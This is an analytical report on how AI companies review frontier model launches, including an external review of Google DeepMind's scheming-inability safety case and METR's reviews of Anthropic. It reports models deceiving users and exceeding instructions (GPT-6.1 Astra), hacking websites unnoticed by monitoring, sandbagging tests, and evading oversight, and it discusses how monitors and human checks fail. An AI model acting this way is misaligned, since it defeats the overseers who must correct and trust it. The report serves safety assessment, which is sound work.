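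Anthropic sets a stricter standard for external reviewers. Neither their organisation nor the people working on the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Employees cannot meet this standard, so the Stress-Testing team is best understood as a well-informed internal critic, separate from the authors but still part of the company. The team also cannot refuse a launch, so it is not a system safety authority.

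The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. Mowshowitz notes that Claude raised a concern he shares, that a company which knows what it will measure may train its models to look good on those measures. The criticism is useful, but Anthropic trained both the reviewer and the models under review, so they may share blind spots.

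### OpenAI and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised and the other of how it reported what it had done.

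Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff wrote reports on what a model could do and how well its safeguards worked. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee with members from different parts of the company, reviewed these reports and made a recommendation. The chief executive or their delegate then made the decision and accepted the remaining risk. The group could not block a launch, so it was a reviewer rather than a system safety authority.

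In September 2024, OpenAI made its board's Safety and Security Committee an oversight body, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. OpenAI said the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the committee could also review management's decisions, and the board could reverse them. Formally, this is a stronger check on an individual launch than Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the committee relies on management to brief it, as the FAA relied on Boeing for information about the 737 MAX.

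It is uncertain whether this procedure stopped Astra. The 2025 framework focused on capabilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, whereas Jain described a model that deceived people and exceeded its instructions. OpenAI may have applied a separate standard. Jain's explanation would fit a refusal by the safety staff, advice from the Safety Advisory Group, a decision by the chief executive alone, or an intervention by the board's committee. If the chief executive decided alone, the same person could decide differently at the next launch when a competitor is ahead, but if the committee stepped in, OpenAI has a working check outside management.

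The decision still counts as evidence that OpenAI can stop a launch at some commercial cost. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits the company for this but objects that the decision was "seemingly unilateral" and that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. Anthropic had made a similar choice in April 2026, when it decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's large increase in capabilities. It instead gave the model to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Both companies can evidently refuse a launch, but this does not show how they would treat a claim that everyone in management wants to believe.

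### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind separated builders from testers more clearly when it released Gemini 2.5 in 2025. According to its technical report, people outside the development team ran separate safety tests to inform the release decision. They told the developers the general findings but withheld the test questions so that nobody could train the model to pass them. The results went to an internal Responsibility and Safety Council. In cybersecurity, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold set to give early warning of a critical level, but the company judged that the model had not reached the critical level itself.

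Under the company's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, a model that reached an alert threshold needed a response plan, which one or more internal councils would review and approve. If a model reached a critical level, an internal governance body had to find the safety case adequate before general release. The framework assigned these approvals to groups, whereas under the Rosenbacke proposal companies would have to name a person.

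| Role | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026, by the rules of April 2025 | Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the claim | Subject experts on the staff | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | Staff |
| Runs the tests | Mostly its own staff, with some outsiders | Mostly its own staff, with some outsiders | Staff outside the development team, with some outsiders |
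| Reviews | Other staff, sometimes including the Stress-Testing team, and selected outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Internal councils |
| Decides | Responsible Scaling Officer, jointly with the chief executive on risk reports | Chief executive or a delegate | An internal governance body |
| Can overrule | The board, through its general power over management | The board, with its Safety and Security Committee | Google, as the parent company |
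| Can change the policy | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting the Trust | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The company |

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind columns rest partly on documents from 2025, and both companies may have changed their arrangements since. Meta and xAI had published less about who does what. Meta's February 2025 framework drew on assessments by internal and external researchers and left "senior-level decision-makers" to classify a model's risk. In August 2025 xAI wrote that it intended to appoint a risk owner for each main area, such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. But Mowshowitz recalls Elon Musk, who runs xAI, saying in 2026 that the company had no safety department because everyone was responsible for safety. If that is accurate, a risk owner at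 xAI would have no specialist staff to produce or challenge the evidence.

### When the policy owner also judges the threshold

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a model has crossed a threshold and propose changes to the policy that defines it. The board must approve each change and the company publishes it with an explanation, so the two officials cannot rewrite a rule secretly or on their own. But the board depends heavily on them to explain why a change is needed.

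For example, Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological weapons in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". The revised threshold depends on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. Mowshowitz considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. About three months after the revision, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold. The revision may not have affected this result, but readers would need to see the company's judgement under the old wording to know.

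Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research again in July 2026. One way to cross it is for the rate of AI progress to double, probably because of AI's own contribution. The rate must now be twice what the company would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it observed before AI contributed significantly. The policy gives the example of a year in which computing power and better methods together would normally produce a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

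Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old peak without AI, and AI tools bring it back to that peak. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, but the company has not crossed this part of the threshold, because progress is no faster than at its old peak. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of a dramatic acceleration, and that a steady trend gives less reason to expect one. The argument is coherent, but a company in that position would depend heavily on AI for its research, and some people would consider that dangerous in itself.

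Anthropic must arrange a full external review if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the same threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. By narrowing the threshold, the company also reduces the number of cases in which a review is compulsory. The Trust's power to request a review at any time is therefore an important safeguard, provided the Trust is willing to use it.

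Model M is the clearest example of how much a rule change can matter. Suppose the policy owner permanently reduces the required number of test projects from twenty to twelve. Testing on only twelve then no longer needs a waiver, and a compliance reviewer will find nothing wrong. But if the model fails all twelve, its true success rate could still be as high as 22 percent at the usual confidence level, compared with 14 percent after twenty failures.

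It makes sense to let the people who run a policy revise it, because they are the first to learn that a test measures the wrong thing or that two clauses conflict. Anthropic listed four shortcomings in October 2024, and its remedy for three of them included changing the policy. After running tests late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because rushed testing had lowered their quality. It had also changed some test tasks without changing the policy, so it clarified whether such changes required a policy change. Finally, it dropped the strict requirement for a margin covering a sixfold increase in scale, because its methods could not reliably show how close a model would come to a threshold after such an increase. Each change is defensible, but together they show how easily a company can change its rules to match its practice.

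Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold, or work around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act cautiously if a model is obviously dangerous but has not technically crossed a threshold. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but he wants a much higher bar for changing them, especially when a decision is pending. Otherwise a company's promises give outsiders little reason for confidence. A policy owner could address much of this objection by applying the old and new wording to the next model and publishing both results.

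### Why companies have weakened their commitments

In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported on a third-party review that found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had found the same tendency in December 2025, with some companies making commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. If a company does not log its changes and the reasons for them, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards.

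Anthropic keeps a log of changes to its safety policy, which makes the largest change unusually easy to examine. Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels, as stated in the May 2025 version. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following all of those recommendations alone. Its new safety roadmaps contain public goals that it explicitly describes as "not hard commitments".

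Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic still promises that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for when all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures. Anthropic also said the rewrite would make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and the regular risk reports do give outsiders more to examine.

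OpenAI had taken a similar step in April 2025. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that developer.

The argument has some force, because a pause by one company does not protect the public if an equally capable and less careful competitor takes its place. But if several companies reason this way, each can cite the others, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that this could lower standards across the industry. Relaxing a limit because of competitors also makes a claim harder to review. An outsider can test whether Model M's risk is below a fixed limit by studying Model M, but to test whether the company was entitled to relax that limit, they also need to know what competitors have built and how they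 protect it. Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information to tell whether its own conditional promises apply.

### How the December 2025 rating scored oversight and audit

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, produced the December 2025 rating. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. They published all 780 scores, each with quotations from the company's framework, their reasoning, and suggestions for improvement.

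Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54 percent.

Anthropic scored 75 percent for having a dedicated executive risk officer because it documented the Responsible Scaling Officer's role in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25 percent each for mentioning a related role, and the other eight companies scored zero. Scores for internal audit were not much better. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development.

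The rating covers only published commitments, so OpenAI's decision on Astra would not have raised its score unless the framework had described who could make such a decision. The researchers also acknowledge that they assessed whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. Anthropic's 75 percent therefore reflects how well it documented the officer's role, and does not remove the worry that the same officer helps both write and apply the rules.

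The researchers based their criteria on an earlier paper by Siméon Campos and colleagues, which adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Campos also co-wrote the rating, so one of the raters had helped write the standard they applied. The researchers published detailed reasoning, which makes this less of a problem, but a company could still score badly just because it prefers a different approach to risk. Anthropic's scores are also out of date because the company rewrote its policy two months later.

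### Yearly reviews of procedure

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examine outside checks of procedure, like the yearly one in Anthropic's policy. They expect such reviews to reassure people inside and outside the company and to make companies more likely to follow their frameworks. The drawbacks are cost, the risk of leaking sensitive information, and possible damage to the company's reputation.

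A company that wants such a review has to decide who will do it, which sources the reviewer can use, how to assess compliance, what to publish, how the findings will affect development and deployment, and when the review will happen. Homewood and colleagues set out a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each decision. These choices largely determine how useful the review is. For example, a reviewer can confirm from finished documents that a report exists, but may need to interview staff and read internal messages to learn that it was written after the decision it was meant to inform.

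Many of Anthropic's commitments suit this kind of check. A reviewer who knows almost nothing about AI can use dates and records to establish whether the company published a risk report every three to six months, gave the full version to at least 200 employees, disclosed each redaction in the public version, and told the board every quarter about reports of possible breaches.

Even a simple deadline can depend on a judgement, however. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post from 2026, argues that the company missed a deadline when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The company's policy required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. A reviewer could easily check the publication date, but would also have to decide whether giving a model to selected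 partners counts as public deployment. The policy lets the company determine whether a model is significantly more capable.

A company can also comply with a procedure while its protection fails. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic's policy requires it either to keep its practices in line with the protections it has described or to track and report noteworthy deviations, so the company could satisfy that rule by reporting the lapse. To find a breach, a compliance reviewer would then have to look at other commitments, such as the promise to maintain these filters. Finding out whether the lapse helped anyone make a weapon would take a different kind of investigation.

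In August 2026, Anthropic argued in part that its monitoring would probably catch a seriously misaligned model. Mowshowitz objects that the company's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents, without the company noticing. Anthropic found out only after events at OpenAI prompted it to conduct a large review of past records. A compliance reviewer could have confirmed that the monitoring system existed and that staff followed the procedure, but to find out whether the system worked, someone would have had to give it a known incident and see whether it raised an alarm.

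## How does an outside reviewer test a safety case, step by step?

A reviewer testing a safety claim has to take its argument apart, while a compliance reviewer can work from dates and records. Six outside reviewers tested a safety case that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, which argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes each stage of their work. The reviewers worked almost entirely from public documents, whereas METR saw confidential material when it reviewed Anthropic's reports.

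### The company's argument

The safety case concerns a model that staff use inside the company. It does not try to prove that the model's aims are good, which would be much harder, and considers only what the model is able to do. The argument has five steps:

1. Ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm to or through their company.
2. The company will oversee the model at least as well as it oversees its staff, so the model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans.
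3. The model would also need at least basic situational awareness.
4. Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these two abilities.
5. Therefore the model could not cause severe harm, even if it had harmful aims.

Stealth here means the ability to get around basic oversight. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes situational awareness as the ability to work out and use relevant details of the environment the model is running in. In one stealth test, the model works as a customer support agent that can resolve more requests by breaking rules, while a separate system makes occasional checks. In one situational awareness test, the model's settings limit its answers to a shorter length than the task requires, so the model has to notice the limit and change the settings.

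Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of five stealth challenges and two of eleven awareness challenges, according to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The claim that the model "lacks the ability" therefore means that it scored below a threshold, and Google called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

### The reviewers and their method

Each reviewer spent about one day a week on the project for three months, or about four person-months in total. Between them they knew system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case before. The company clarified the intent of its main claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end.

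The team used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's (2020) method for building and checking safety cases. Bloomfield was one of the six reviewers. Under this method, a safety case is a tree in which the top claim rests on sub-claims and every branch ends in evidence. Wherever possible, the sub-claims should together guarantee the claim above them, not just make it likely. This often requires an extra claim that the list of sub-claims is complete. Model M's four sub-claims about leaked files lacked this extra claim, so nobody noticed the route through the code-sharing website.

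Assurance 2.0 distinguishes two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak or does not bear on the claim, as the six-hour cut-off did for Model M's test projects. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a record of Model M finishing a week-long project for the research staff. A case succeeds only when no remaining credible doubt would change its conclusion. Smaller doubts may remain if the company has examined and deliberately accepted them.

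The reviewers began by reading the safety case separately and writing down their doubts, so that they would not all adopt the first person's opinion. Their combined notes already contained many of the problems that later stages worked out in detail. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance found more of these problems. When the team returned to the notes at the end, it found a few important doubts it had not pursued. One was that the safety case treats an ability as either present or absent, although a model may have part of it.

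### Purpose and scope

The reviewers first asked which decision the safety case was meant to support, but they could not tell. Google DeepMind's published summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, which suggests it played some part in the release. But the September 2025 edition of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its thresholds for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only".

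The claim's scope was also unclear. In the company's diagram of the argument, the top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The abstract uses the more cautious phrase "almost certainly incapable", and the text mostly discusses harm through scheming. Taken literally, the claim in the diagram also covers a misaligned model that does damage without hiding anything. The reviewers recommended either narrowing the claim or adding arguments that address the other routes to harm.

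Their own definition of severe harm is a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They based these figures on New York's law on advanced AI and a British government scale.

The company expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. During that time, it would be trying to improve its models' planning and awareness of their surroundings, because these abilities make a product more useful. The reviewers therefore wanted the safety case to specify what observation would invalidate it.

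### System and environment

Next, the reviewers asked what system the claim was about. Staff use the language model with other software that gives it instructions, stores its memory and connects it to tools, while monitors and people watch what it does. The reviewers drew a diagram of eleven components and concluded that the company's tests covered only one, the language model. This gap matters most for situational awareness, because a model that cannot work out on its own where it is running may find the answer in its instructions or in notes from an earlier session.

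They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A fault in a model that helps maintain Android or Google's cloud services could affect far more people than a fault in a research tool.

### Risk pathways and criticality

The reviewers then worked out independently how an internally used model could cause severe harm. They found two broad kinds of pathway. In the first, a model weakens the company's safety systems, and a later model exploits the weakness. The weakening could be deliberate, or it could happen because staff gradually rely on AI so much that they no longer understand their own systems. In the second, a model causes the harm directly, either through misaligned action or because an employee has given it too much access.

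In one scenario, an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of an important service. A colleague approves the changes without noticing the danger, and an ordinary rise in traffic later causes an outage for payment companies, airlines and hospitals. The agent needs to be able to write code, but doesn't need stealth or situational awareness. The scenario counts against the broad claim in the diagram but not the narrower claim about scheming, because the agent has no hidden aim.

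The deliberate version of the first pathway is more directly relevant to scheming. The reviewers thought a model would probably need situational awareness for this but not the stealth of the most skilled humans, since people cannot closely check everything AI writes. They rated this pathway's plausibility as low to moderate and rising. The team based these ratings on judgement rather than measurements.

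The reviewers used the pathways to help decide how rigorous the safety case needed to be. Carmakers judge this from how severe a harm would be, how many situations expose people to it, and how well anyone could control it. The reviewers considered the possible harm severe and the exposure substantial. They were unsure about control, because scheming is by definition hard to detect. A comparable hazard in a car or an aircraft would call for the strictest checks, including numerical limits on risk and independent assessment. The published safety case included no such analysis.

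### Logic and theory

Two reviewers each examined one branch of the argument for logical gaps and then criticised the other's work. Their final list has twenty defeaters, ten of which the company had already pointed out. For example, it had noted that a model can act faster than the people overseeing it, and that its comparisons with human performance relied on few people. These disclosures made the reviewers' work easier, but the company did not estimate how much risk these doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

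The argument assumes that a model needs both stealth and awareness to cause severe harm. If so, showing that the model lacks either one is enough to rule out that harm. The reviewers doubted the assumption because a stealthy model with little awareness might get the information it lacks from its instructions. They wanted the company to show that the model lacks both abilities.

Suppose the company is 90 percent sure that the model lacks stealth and, independently, 90 percent sure that it lacks awareness. If harm requires both abilities, the company can be 99 percent sure that the model is safe. If either ability is enough, it can be only 81 percent sure. The chance that the model is dangerous is nineteen times as high in the second case, although the test results are the same.

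The reviewers therefore checked the evidence for the theory that harm requires both. The company cited expert consensus to support the claim that situational awareness is necessary. One of its two main sources explains why a deceptive model would need such awareness, but also describes ways for AI to go wrong without it. The sources give no clear reason to treat "basic" awareness as the minimum. The company promised "threat modelling and examples" for the premise about human oversight, but the reviewers found only a short comparison between AI models and employees.

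### One defeater in full

The company states this premise in its diagram as "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", and infers from it how much stealth a model would need to cause such harm. If an employee with no special skill at concealment could cause severe harm, a model under similar oversight might be able to as well, so its poor results on the stealth tests would be less reassuring.

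The reviewers responded by citing two accidents. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a harmful change even though nobody was trying to hide it.

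Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it does not count as an example. The CrowdStrike outage is well above the threshold and is enough to refute the premise as written, which makes no exception for accidents.

But the company's reasoning was about employees who deliberately sabotage their employer, and the CrowdStrike outage was an accident. Controls that miss an honest mistake may still deter a saboteur, who risks dismissal or prison and may need help from colleagues. A saboteur also has to know which change would do great damage, while an accident takes only one bad change among many routine ones. CrowdStrike's controls may also have been weaker than Google's.

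On the other hand, if a dangerous change can get through as an honest mistake, someone who makes it on purpose may not need much stealth either. Catching the culprit afterwards does not undo the damage, and the threat of prison does not deter a model. The accidents therefore rebut the premise as written but only undercut the version the company probably meant. They weaken the reason for believing that only an exceptionally stealthy saboteur could succeed, but they do not show that an ordinary one would.

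The reviewers mention a better example only briefly, in an appendix. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on unauthorised trades that its trader Jérôme Kerviel had concealed. He acted deliberately, and the loss was several times the reviewers' threshold. The company could reply that Kerviel was unusually good at concealment, which would make him one of the few people its argument allows for. To settle that, the reviewers would have had to examine how much skill the concealment took.

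The company could answer the defeater by limiting the premise to deliberate harm. It would then list the important systems that one employee or one model can change, and show what would stop a harmful change to each. To test those controls, it could have staff submit harmless changes that break the rules, then count how many the usual checks catch. A high catch rate would support the narrower premise, while a low one would mean that a model needs less stealth than the company assumed.

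### Weighing the test results

A test result supports a claim only if the result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose that a model without some ability fails a test with probability 0.95, while a model with the ability fails with probability 0.3, perhaps because it chose a poor approach. Before the test, a reviewer thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that the model lacks the ability. If the model fails, the reviewer multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

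4 × 0.95 / 0.3 ≈ 12.7.

The odds are now about 12.7 to 1, so the reviewer's confidence that the model lacks the ability rises from 80 percent to about 93 percent.

The result would be much weaker evidence if an able model might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If sandbagging raised the able model's chance of failure to 0.9, the odds would rise only from 4:1 to about 4.2:1. The company acknowledged that sandbagging could have affected its results, but the reviewers found no argument that ruled it out.

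Similar tests also add less evidence than the same number of independent tests. If a model failed eleven independent tests like the first one, the odds would rise to about 1.3 million to 1. But nine of the eleven awareness tests depend on whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file. The reviewers thought the set amounted to about three distinct tests, and three independent failures would give odds of only about 127 to 1.

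The reviewers graded how strongly the evidence supported each claim instead of publishing numbers of this kind, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. Bloomfield and Rushby also advise against such numbers in most cases. They cite a study of twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety case, which found that every method could give implausible answers on altered versions of the original examples.

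| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate support | Weak support |
| The model does poorly on the tests | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| The model lacks the ability in real use | Weak support | Weak support |

Two of the stealth tests provided most of the support. In one, the model had to cover up an action, and in the other, it had to avoid detection by an automated monitor. A third, the customer support task, was less informative because a model could fail it through bad planning. In another test, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 percent of the time, which the reviewers counted as weak evidence against the company's claim.

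The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the results from different angles, but its outputs were "not directly useful". The team recommends trying it if time permits. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which had already applied Assurance 2.0 to an AI safety case, had the similarly modest goal of producing useful comparisons even if the method could not produce a reliable overall probability.

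*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler method, which counts how many of the known defeaters a company has resolved. A company that had resolved fifteen out of twenty would score 15|20. The score is easy to check, but it does not show whether the other five are trivial or fatal. It also gives the company a reason not to look for more defeaters.

### Three counter-cases

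Finally, the reviewers developed counter-cases. In Assurance 2.0, a counter-case is a full argument for the opposite of the top claim, preferably written by a different team. The reviewers made the more limited argument that the company had not justified its claim that the model could not cause severe harm, rather than arguing that it would.

The first counter-case is that the tests cannot support such a strong conclusion. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, critical industries usually require less than one failure in a billion demands, and testing alone cannot establish this. By the same calculation as for Model M's test projects, establishing it would take about three billion tests in a row without a failure.

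That comparison is somewhat unfair when the argument is about inability. Someone who cannot lift 50 kilograms does not need a billion attempts to show that they cannot lift 100. But this reasoning works only if the tests are easier than the harmful task, and the company worried that its tests might be too hard or too specific. The reviewers' other objections to the tests, about sandbagging and narrow coverage, are stronger.

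The second counter-case is that the company relies too much on human oversight. AI models can produce more work than people can carefully check, and copies of the same model may all make the same mistake. Staff may also tire of false alarms or trust the model too readily. If the model helps write the software that monitors AI, that software is no longer an independent check.

Third, testing a product is not enough without also checking the organisation behind it. A result for one version of a model may not apply to the next unless the company controls and records every change. The company also has to protect its testing software from interference, employ competent testers, and give someone the authority to stop a deployment. The safety case did not cover these matters, although the company may have handled some of them properly.

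### Was the review fair?

The reviewers praised the safety case for being unusually explicit about its argument, its dependence on tests and some of its weaknesses, and commended the company for releasing its tests. A vaguer document would have given them less to criticise, so a long list of defeaters does not mean this safety case was worse than others. They warned that published criticism might discourage companies from sharing safety cases.

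They judged the case as though it supported a decision to use the model, which would be too strict if the case was exploratory research. But Google DeepMind later relied on the same argument in an actual safety assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. In November 2025, outside testers reported that the model had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind concluded that severe harm was still very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. It had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven awareness challenges. The company still called the approach exploratory and had other evidence about the model.

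Some of the reviewers' complaints concern their chosen method more than the model's safety. One complaint was that the argument broke several conventions for presenting claims and evidence, but the company had not promised to follow them, and an argument that breaks them can still be correct. The reviewers also aimed to show that the model was not safe to use. This helps counter a developer's bias towards its own conclusion, but it can lead reviewers to give too much weight to weak objections. The CrowdStrike defeater might have been more precise if the company had challenged it early on.

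The reviewers recommend naming the organisation, not individual employees, as the author of a safety case, because people find it uncomfortable to give and receive criticism. This is sensible for the title page, but inside the company a named claim owner still has to accept or answer each defeater.

### What more access would have settled

With access to the company's staff and records, the reviewers could have quickly learned whether the safety case had influenced a decision, which employees used the model, and what tools and permissions it had. They also wanted to see any list of hazards, records of test runs, and evidence of how well human and automated monitors performed. If the company had no such records, that would have been an important finding.

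With access to the model, the reviewers could have run new tests, changed the instructions, and tried the model with the memory and tools that staff used. They could then have checked whether the awareness results were due to the narrow test set. More access would not have corrected the mismatch between the broad top claim and the narrower argument. It might not have ruled out sandbagging either, because a model that held back in the company's tests might also hold back in the reviewers' tests.

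The company has since answered one of the questions about scope. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the review, defines internal deployment as use restricted to Google employees and singles out high-risk internal uses, such as building security systems or automating AI research. If a model is stealthy and aware enough that the company cannot rule out it significantly undermining human control, the company must periodically assess the remaining risk. But the framework requires a full safety case only at higher thresholds, which for this kind of risk depend on how far AI speeds up or automates AI research.

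*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI staff member, calls the new threshold for stealth and awareness vague because the framework does not specify which tests would show that a model had reached it. The framework also leaves open when outside experts would take part and what information they would receive.

A more cooperative process could also have saved time. When the reviewers found that the safety case did not clearly define its system and purpose, they could have returned it and waited for a better version. Instead they spent much of the project reconstructing what was missing. Their review appeared almost a year after the safety case, long after its four-month period had ended and Gemini 3 Pro had replaced the model. Six people working full-time could do four person-months of work in about three weeks, if they could divide it evenly and the company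 answered their questions promptly.

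## What did outsiders find when AI companies let them in, and on what terms?

METR could question Anthropic's staff directly, unlike the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it reviewed all or part of five Anthropic reports and published one assessment of its own.

In all five reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk, but it was often less satisfied with Anthropic's reasons. In its first two reviews, METR graded each major claim separately on whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR believed the claim. METR could base the last grade on any evidence, including its own tests, so it could accept a claim that Anthropic had argued badly.

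| Published | Subject | Access | Anthropic's rights over the text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, written answers, one checklist interview | Review before publication; no changes | Risk is very low; argument mostly adequate |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto and redaction; one point reworded | Risk is very low; several supporting claims are weak |
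| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Report and other non-public material | Not mentioned in the published summary | Risk is very low; the report does not adequately support this |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August risk report | Internal version of the report only | Veto and redaction; neither used | Risk is probably low; the report is far from ruling out misalignment |
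| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, in the August risk report | Private report and extensive internal data | Redaction | Risk was low, but models may have crossed a warning threshold |
| 5 November 2026 | Speed of Anthropic's research (METR's own assessment) | Internal data, about fifteen interviews | Redaction; most of the key evidence removed | Models are improving about twice as fast as before |

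### The assurance checklist

The first review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of its pilot report on sabotage and marked the passages it planned to remove. The team could discuss the draft with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It could also ask Apollo Research, another evaluator, what Apollo had seen when testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.

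Much of the argument depended on facts about the model's training that no outsider could observe. METR therefore sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, which set out the assumptions METR wanted to rely on. The company had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. Among the assumptions were that:

- nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly hide a dangerous ability;
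- the model had no surprising features that METR had not heard about;
- nobody had seen the model do badly on tests on purpose at any point in training;
- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic's staff had seen;
- Anthropic was not holding back anything else that researchers would consider essential.

With the checklist, a company would have to give a false answer in writing to hide an awkward fact that it could otherwise just leave out. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was false could object.

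METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to see whether they would describe the facts the same way. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR finished the review, it had managed only one such interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

One interview is a weak check. If one in five relevant employees would know that an answer was false and say so, a single interview would expose it 20 percent of the time, while fifteen independent interviews would expose it about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁵). The real figure for fifteen would probably be lower, because colleagues tend to know the same things.

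The checklist exposed one mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and it becomes less trustworthy if training has rewarded the model for making it look good. Anthropic had assumed its answer was right, a mistake an honest company can make. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

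METR could not check everything it was told. For example, it had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into newer models.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, while the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant. METR calls an issue significant if it makes a claim meaningfully uncertain without changing the report's main conclusion. Some of the final 12 issues were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 had been removed. Anthropic had addressed some by improving the report and others by explaining itself to METR. Readers of the final versions can see how many issues there were, but they can't tell how far the report's first draft fell short.

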